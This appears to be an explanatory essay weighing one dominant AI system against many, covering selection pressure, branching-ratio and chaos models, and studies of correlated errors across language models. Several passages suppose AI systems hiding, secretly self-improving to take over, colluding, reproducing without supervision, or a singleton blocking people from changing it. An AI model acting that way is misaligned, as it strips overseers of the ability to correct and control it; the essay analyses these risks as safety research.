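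Ten systems are much safer than one if the sound ones can contain a flawed system, but much more dangerous if a single flawed system can do irreversible damage. This comparison assumes that the systems' flaws are independent, which is unlikely if all ten are built on the same model.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario with more than one ending. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a company publishes a powerful model with protections against misuse, and a group of researchers removes them. Criminals use the altered copies, which nobody can recall, to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. AI-assisted defences later bring some stability, but people trust each other less. In a happier ending, AI progress stalls and widely available models become ordinary tools. The two endings illustrate how wide access could be much safer at one level of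 capability than at another.

### When competition preserves human values

Even AI systems with good values might lose them if every act of kindness put them at a competitive disadvantage. But human values developed under competition. People who helped each other and punished cheats could defeat people who acted alone, and rules such as "don't steal" helped large groups stay together. Competition can therefore preserve generosity and fairness when they help a group succeed.

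Competition can leave more than one kind of winner. Thousands of species of plankton compete for light and nutrients in the same water. A common strategy also gives others a reason to find its weakness. If 90% of bakeries used the same purchasing agent, the mills would learn how to get high prices out of it, and a bakery with an unusual agent might pay less.

Cooperative values are more likely to survive if no agent can defeat all the others combined, and if agents can gain from trade, communicate and remember who cheated. It also helps if they can't easily calculate when cheating would benefit them. An agent that can't work out every case is better off following a general rule against theft, but one that could predict exactly when it would escape punishment might abandon the rule.

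AI systems could meet some of these conditions better than people do. They can keep complete records of past dealings and may be able to inspect each other closely enough to make deception difficult. But they could also differ far more in power than people do, which would make the strongest less dependent on the others' goodwill.

But the values that survived might not protect people. Hendrycks expects AI systems to return each other's favours, but he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. A bakery's agent and a mill's agent could stay honest with each other for centuries without caring whether anyone eats the bread. People would have a better chance if most AI systems started out valuing them and could form an alliance against those that didn't. The alliance would have to act while it was stronger than its opponents, and its members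 would have to keep valuing people as they themselves changed.

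## Does the number of systems change the outcome?

Ellen expects the same end whether one AI system dominates or many coexist. To test that, we can ask what could correct an error in each case and what could take the correction away:

| | Control from outside | Control from inside |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant system** | People might withhold repairs or electricity. A system that can defeat any threat could defeat this one too. | One set of checks covers every part. If the checks have a blind spot, nobody outside can step in. |
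| **Many systems** | Laws, customers and rival systems can punish a system that does harm. Collusion, or competition between countries, can weaken all of these. | Each system has its own values and checks. A rival without them may grow faster, and similar training may give them all the same faults. |

Outside control looks so weak in the top left cell because the singleton there is the AI itself. If the singleton were instead a world government with AI systems working under it, outside control could be stronger than it is today, since no company could escape a tax or a safety rule by moving to another country. So a singleton could be the best or the worst case for outside control, depending on whether people or machines are in charge.

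### Whether a singleton escapes selection

Some of Ellen's critics argue that an aligned singleton would end the competition that drives selection. One of them wrote that conditions on Earth would then depend on the system's decisions, and that selection would determine nothing important.

Ellen focuses on the parts within a system rather than the number of systems. A human body is one organism, but viruses and cancer cells still multiply inside it. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, he expects variants of an AGI's code to compete for hardware as computer viruses do, and some to combine into packages that spread together. On this view, whether there is one system or many affects, at most, how long the process takes.

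A commenter on the theory took the comparison with cancer further. Most human cells don't turn cancerous, the immune system attacks many that do, and medicine treats some of the rest. If all of that fails, one person dies and the cancer doesn't spread to anyone else. A failure in a singleton wouldn't be contained in this way, so its internal defences would have to be nearly perfect. The commenter thought several competing AI systems would be worse still, because selection would then act on whole systems as well as on their parts.

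Ellen expects selection to remove checks that protect people. Evolution preserves the immune system because it helps the body survive, but those checks wouldn't help the machinery survive.

The disagreement is about whether selection needs separate owners or only parts that copy themselves with variation. Ellen is right that it doesn't need separate owners. None of the three conditions Hendrycks lists (variation, retention and differential fitness) involves ownership, and a chip plant with one owner could meet all of them.

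But an owner can decide which parts of an AI system get copied. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that such choices may keep selfish traits from spreading even in a ruthless market. It agrees with him that AI systems could seriously endanger people if they reproduced without supervision.

This suggests one way the number of systems matters. A singleton can impose one rule about copying on all its parts. With many systems, a careful owner can approve only exact copies of a tested design, but can't make a careless rival do the same. Landry and Ellen claim that number affects only the timing. That holds only if no supervisor, however powerful, could control copying well enough, which is the disputed step in their argument about built-in control.

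A singleton might also split into many agents. *AI will multiply* suggests that an AI system could do this because small agents can need fewer resources and a population is harder to wipe out. A reader replied that a program running on millions of computers would keep working if half of them failed, and would still be one agent. So a system doesn't need to divide to survive accidents, though it might still divide to save resources.

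### Many systems as a danger and as a safeguard

Others think the number of systems makes a large difference, but disagree about whether having more of them would make the outcome better or worse. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a singleton would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt, whereas many agents could settle into a stable distribution of power. He also thinks many systems are more likely than one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and hardware can grow only so fast.

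*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues the opposite. If many people own obedient AI systems that can improve themselves, one owner may eventually tell a system to hide, build robots in secret, and improve itself until it can take over. Better network security wouldn't prevent this if the system could develop new weapons in a hidden factory.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes two kinds of world with many AI systems, an oligopoly of a few and a "fully diluted" world with almost unlimited numbers of them. Five governments could inspect each other's factories and agree on what to do about a hidden factory. If there were five million owners instead, somebody would be much more likely to try a takeover, and nobody could watch them all.

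### An illustration with several systems

The branching ratio can show when adding systems makes a group less stable. This illustration uses assumed numbers. Each event directly triggers 0.5 further events in its own system and 0.05 in each of the other systems. With *K* systems, the overall branching ratio is

0.5 + 0.05 × (*K* − 1)

If people send the whole group 100 requests an hour, the totals are:

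| Number of systems | Overall branching ratio | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 222 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 1 | no finite average |

The second system adds 22 events an hour, and the tenth adds 1,000. With eleven systems, every chain of events still ends eventually, but the average length of a chain is infinite, and with twelve, some chains never end.

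This happens because each new system reacts to events in all the others, as it might if every agent read the same price list or noticeboard. Now suppose instead that each event triggers a total of 0.45 further events across all the other systems, however many there are. The ratio is then 0.95 whether there are two systems or two thousand. This assumption fits agents that deal with only a few partners at a time. If a bakery's agent asks five mills for quotes, a new mill may replace one of them without adding any messages.

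The ratio also stays the same if the same machinery has fewer owners. Suppose a single system has eleven modules, and each triggers 0.5 events in itself and 0.05 in each of the other ten. Its ratio is 1, the same as for eleven rival systems, because the ratio depends on how strongly the parts affect each other. A count of owners can reveal little about this. In the Hugging Face incident, one company ran all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board.

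Ownership still affects who can weaken the links. If the strength of each link falls from 0.05 to 0.04, eleven modules have a ratio of 0.9 and produce 1,000 events an hour. A single owner could order that change, but eleven owners would have to agree on it. If one owner disconnected its system instead, the other ten would have a ratio of 0.95, so each owner would benefit if another disconnected first.

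### When several learners predict the same thing

The branching illustration leaves out learning. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that both predict and influence an outcome, such as investment funds that predict a price and trade on that prediction. Each learner's prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and a number sets how strong its influence is. For a fund, this number could stand for its capital.

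In the simplest version, each learner combines two pieces of information, giving weight *p* to one and 1 − *p* to the other. After every round, it adjusts *p* to reduce its error. If all the learners start with the same weight and adjust it at the same rate, the next weight is

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(*u*(*p* − *v*)))

Here *v* is the weight at which the learners could settle, and *u* measures how strongly they correct their errors. In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, *v* is 0.7 and *u* is 20*η*(1 + *L*), where *η* is the learning rate and *L* is the learners' total influence.

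When the learners are close to 0.7, each round multiplies their distance from it by about 1 − 0.21*u*. This factor works like *g* in the flour market. With a learning rate of 0.05, the factor is −0.89 when *L* is 8, so the learners overshoot by less each time and settle. When *L* is 9, it is −1.1, and the swings grow. Eight learners with an influence of 1 each would therefore settle. Nine wouldn't, but neither would a single learner with an influence of 9.

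Piliouras and Yu found chaos when *L* was 14. From a start of 0.2, the formula gives weights of about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 in the next five rounds, with no repeating pattern. In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost alike can drift far apart, come back together and separate again, so nobody can forecast them far ahead. The learners' errors also varied chaotically, and the chaos persisted when the learners had only noisy data.

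Piliouras and Yu prove, under some technical conditions, that learners settle if their learning rates are low enough. They also prove that, in the version with two pieces of information, chaos begins at any fixed learning rate once total influence is large enough, whether it comes from many weak learners or one strong one. Adding funds therefore doesn't bring chaos closer if they only divide the same capital into smaller amounts. Slower learning also helps. With *L* at 14, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.03 brings the factor back to −0.89.

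The proof of chaos uses learners that start alike, so they behave as one learner with their combined influence. It doesn't show how far different learners could offset each other's mistakes. Piliouras and Yu also don't know whether other learning methods have a similar threshold.

### How different today's models are

If many AI systems make the same mistakes, they offer less protection than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. With 349 models and about 12,000 other questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

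Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying from several leading companies may therefore add less variety than buyers expect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

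A common formula converts a group of *n* similar systems into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two systems' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to models that judge which of two answers is better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to another panel of judges, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to numerical estimates.

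| Source | Group | Error correlation | Equivalent independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
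| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 1.8 independent ones (1/0.56). In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as the three Gemini models were.

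The equivalent number measures how much the average of the judges' errors varies, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Diversity doesn't help much if it comes from adding weak judges. The majority vote of the three judges from different companies was right 93% of the time. Adding the Gemini models and five small open models to the six leading judges doubled the equivalent number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

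A majority vote among models sometimes does worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

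### Whether the similarity is real

Models might miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they accounted for question difficulty, the excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But their method can also hide real similarity. OpenAI's models didn't seem unusually similar when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. If all the models in a study miss a question because they share a blind spot, the analysis counts the question as hard. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right for their data.

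Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the two by using the small models' mistakes to measure difficulty. The correlation between leading models then stayed almost the same on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though the small models' mistakes may not show what is hard for leading models.

When someone relies on one AI system to catch another's errors, both systems miss a shared error whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training models on different data could reduce shared blind spots but might not help with questions that are simply hard.

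Evidence about open-ended answers is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 models often gave strikingly similar answers to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally look very different. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they still passed the study's threshold for similarity 20% to 32% of the time.

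Some similarity remained after that correction, since the original study's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. They also found that different prompts produced more varied answers. Their study had no human answers for comparison, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included them. Across 23 models and 13 languages, most pairs of models answered more alike than people did. Switching to another model still gave more variety than asking the same one again.

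Incentives can also change how often models agree. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), almost every pair of models agreed more often when agreement earned a reward, and less often when disagreement did. Pairs that were alike to begin with agreed more in both cases. Similar systems may therefore collude more easily and have more trouble taking different roles when people need them to.

The earlier comparison of ten systems assumed that each had an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. Correlation makes it less likely that any system is flawed, but far more likely that most are. Suppose each system still has a 10% chance of a flaw, but there is a 44% chance that all ten are alike, either all flawed or all sound, and that otherwise their flaws are independent. Any two systems then have a correlation of 0.44. The chance that at least one is flawed falls from 65% to about 41%, while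 the chance that more than half are flawed rises from 0.015% to about 4.4%. The 0.44 comes from judging answers, and nobody has measured the correlation between hidden flaws in values.

### Errors that can't be undone

Rivals are most useful when people can still undo an error. If one company's agent treats customers badly, the customers can see that another company's agent does better, and switch. The same mistake by a singleton might go unnoticed, because people would have no other system to compare it with. If the singleton also prevented people from changing it, the mistake could last as long as the singleton did.

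Having many systems is more dangerous when any one of them can do permanent damage. Suppose each powerful system has a 0.5% chance every year of doing something irreversible, such as releasing an engineered disease. If the systems act independently and none of them stops another, the chance of this happening within 50 years is about 22% with one system and 92% with ten.

Ten systems are as safe as one if the other systems stop nine attempts out of ten. In general, *K* systems are as safe as one if they stop a share 1 − 1/*K* of the attempts, so a hundred systems would have to stop 99%. Systems can only stop an attempt they recognise in time, which is harder if they all have the same blind spot. A fault that spreads between systems, for example through shared code, could also disable the systems that would otherwise stop the attempt.

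The comparison also leaves out the chance that a singleton has bad values from the start. If that chance is 10% and nobody can correct the values afterwards, the total risk over 50 years rises from 22% to about 30%. Ten systems would then have to stop about 86% of attempts to be as safe as one.
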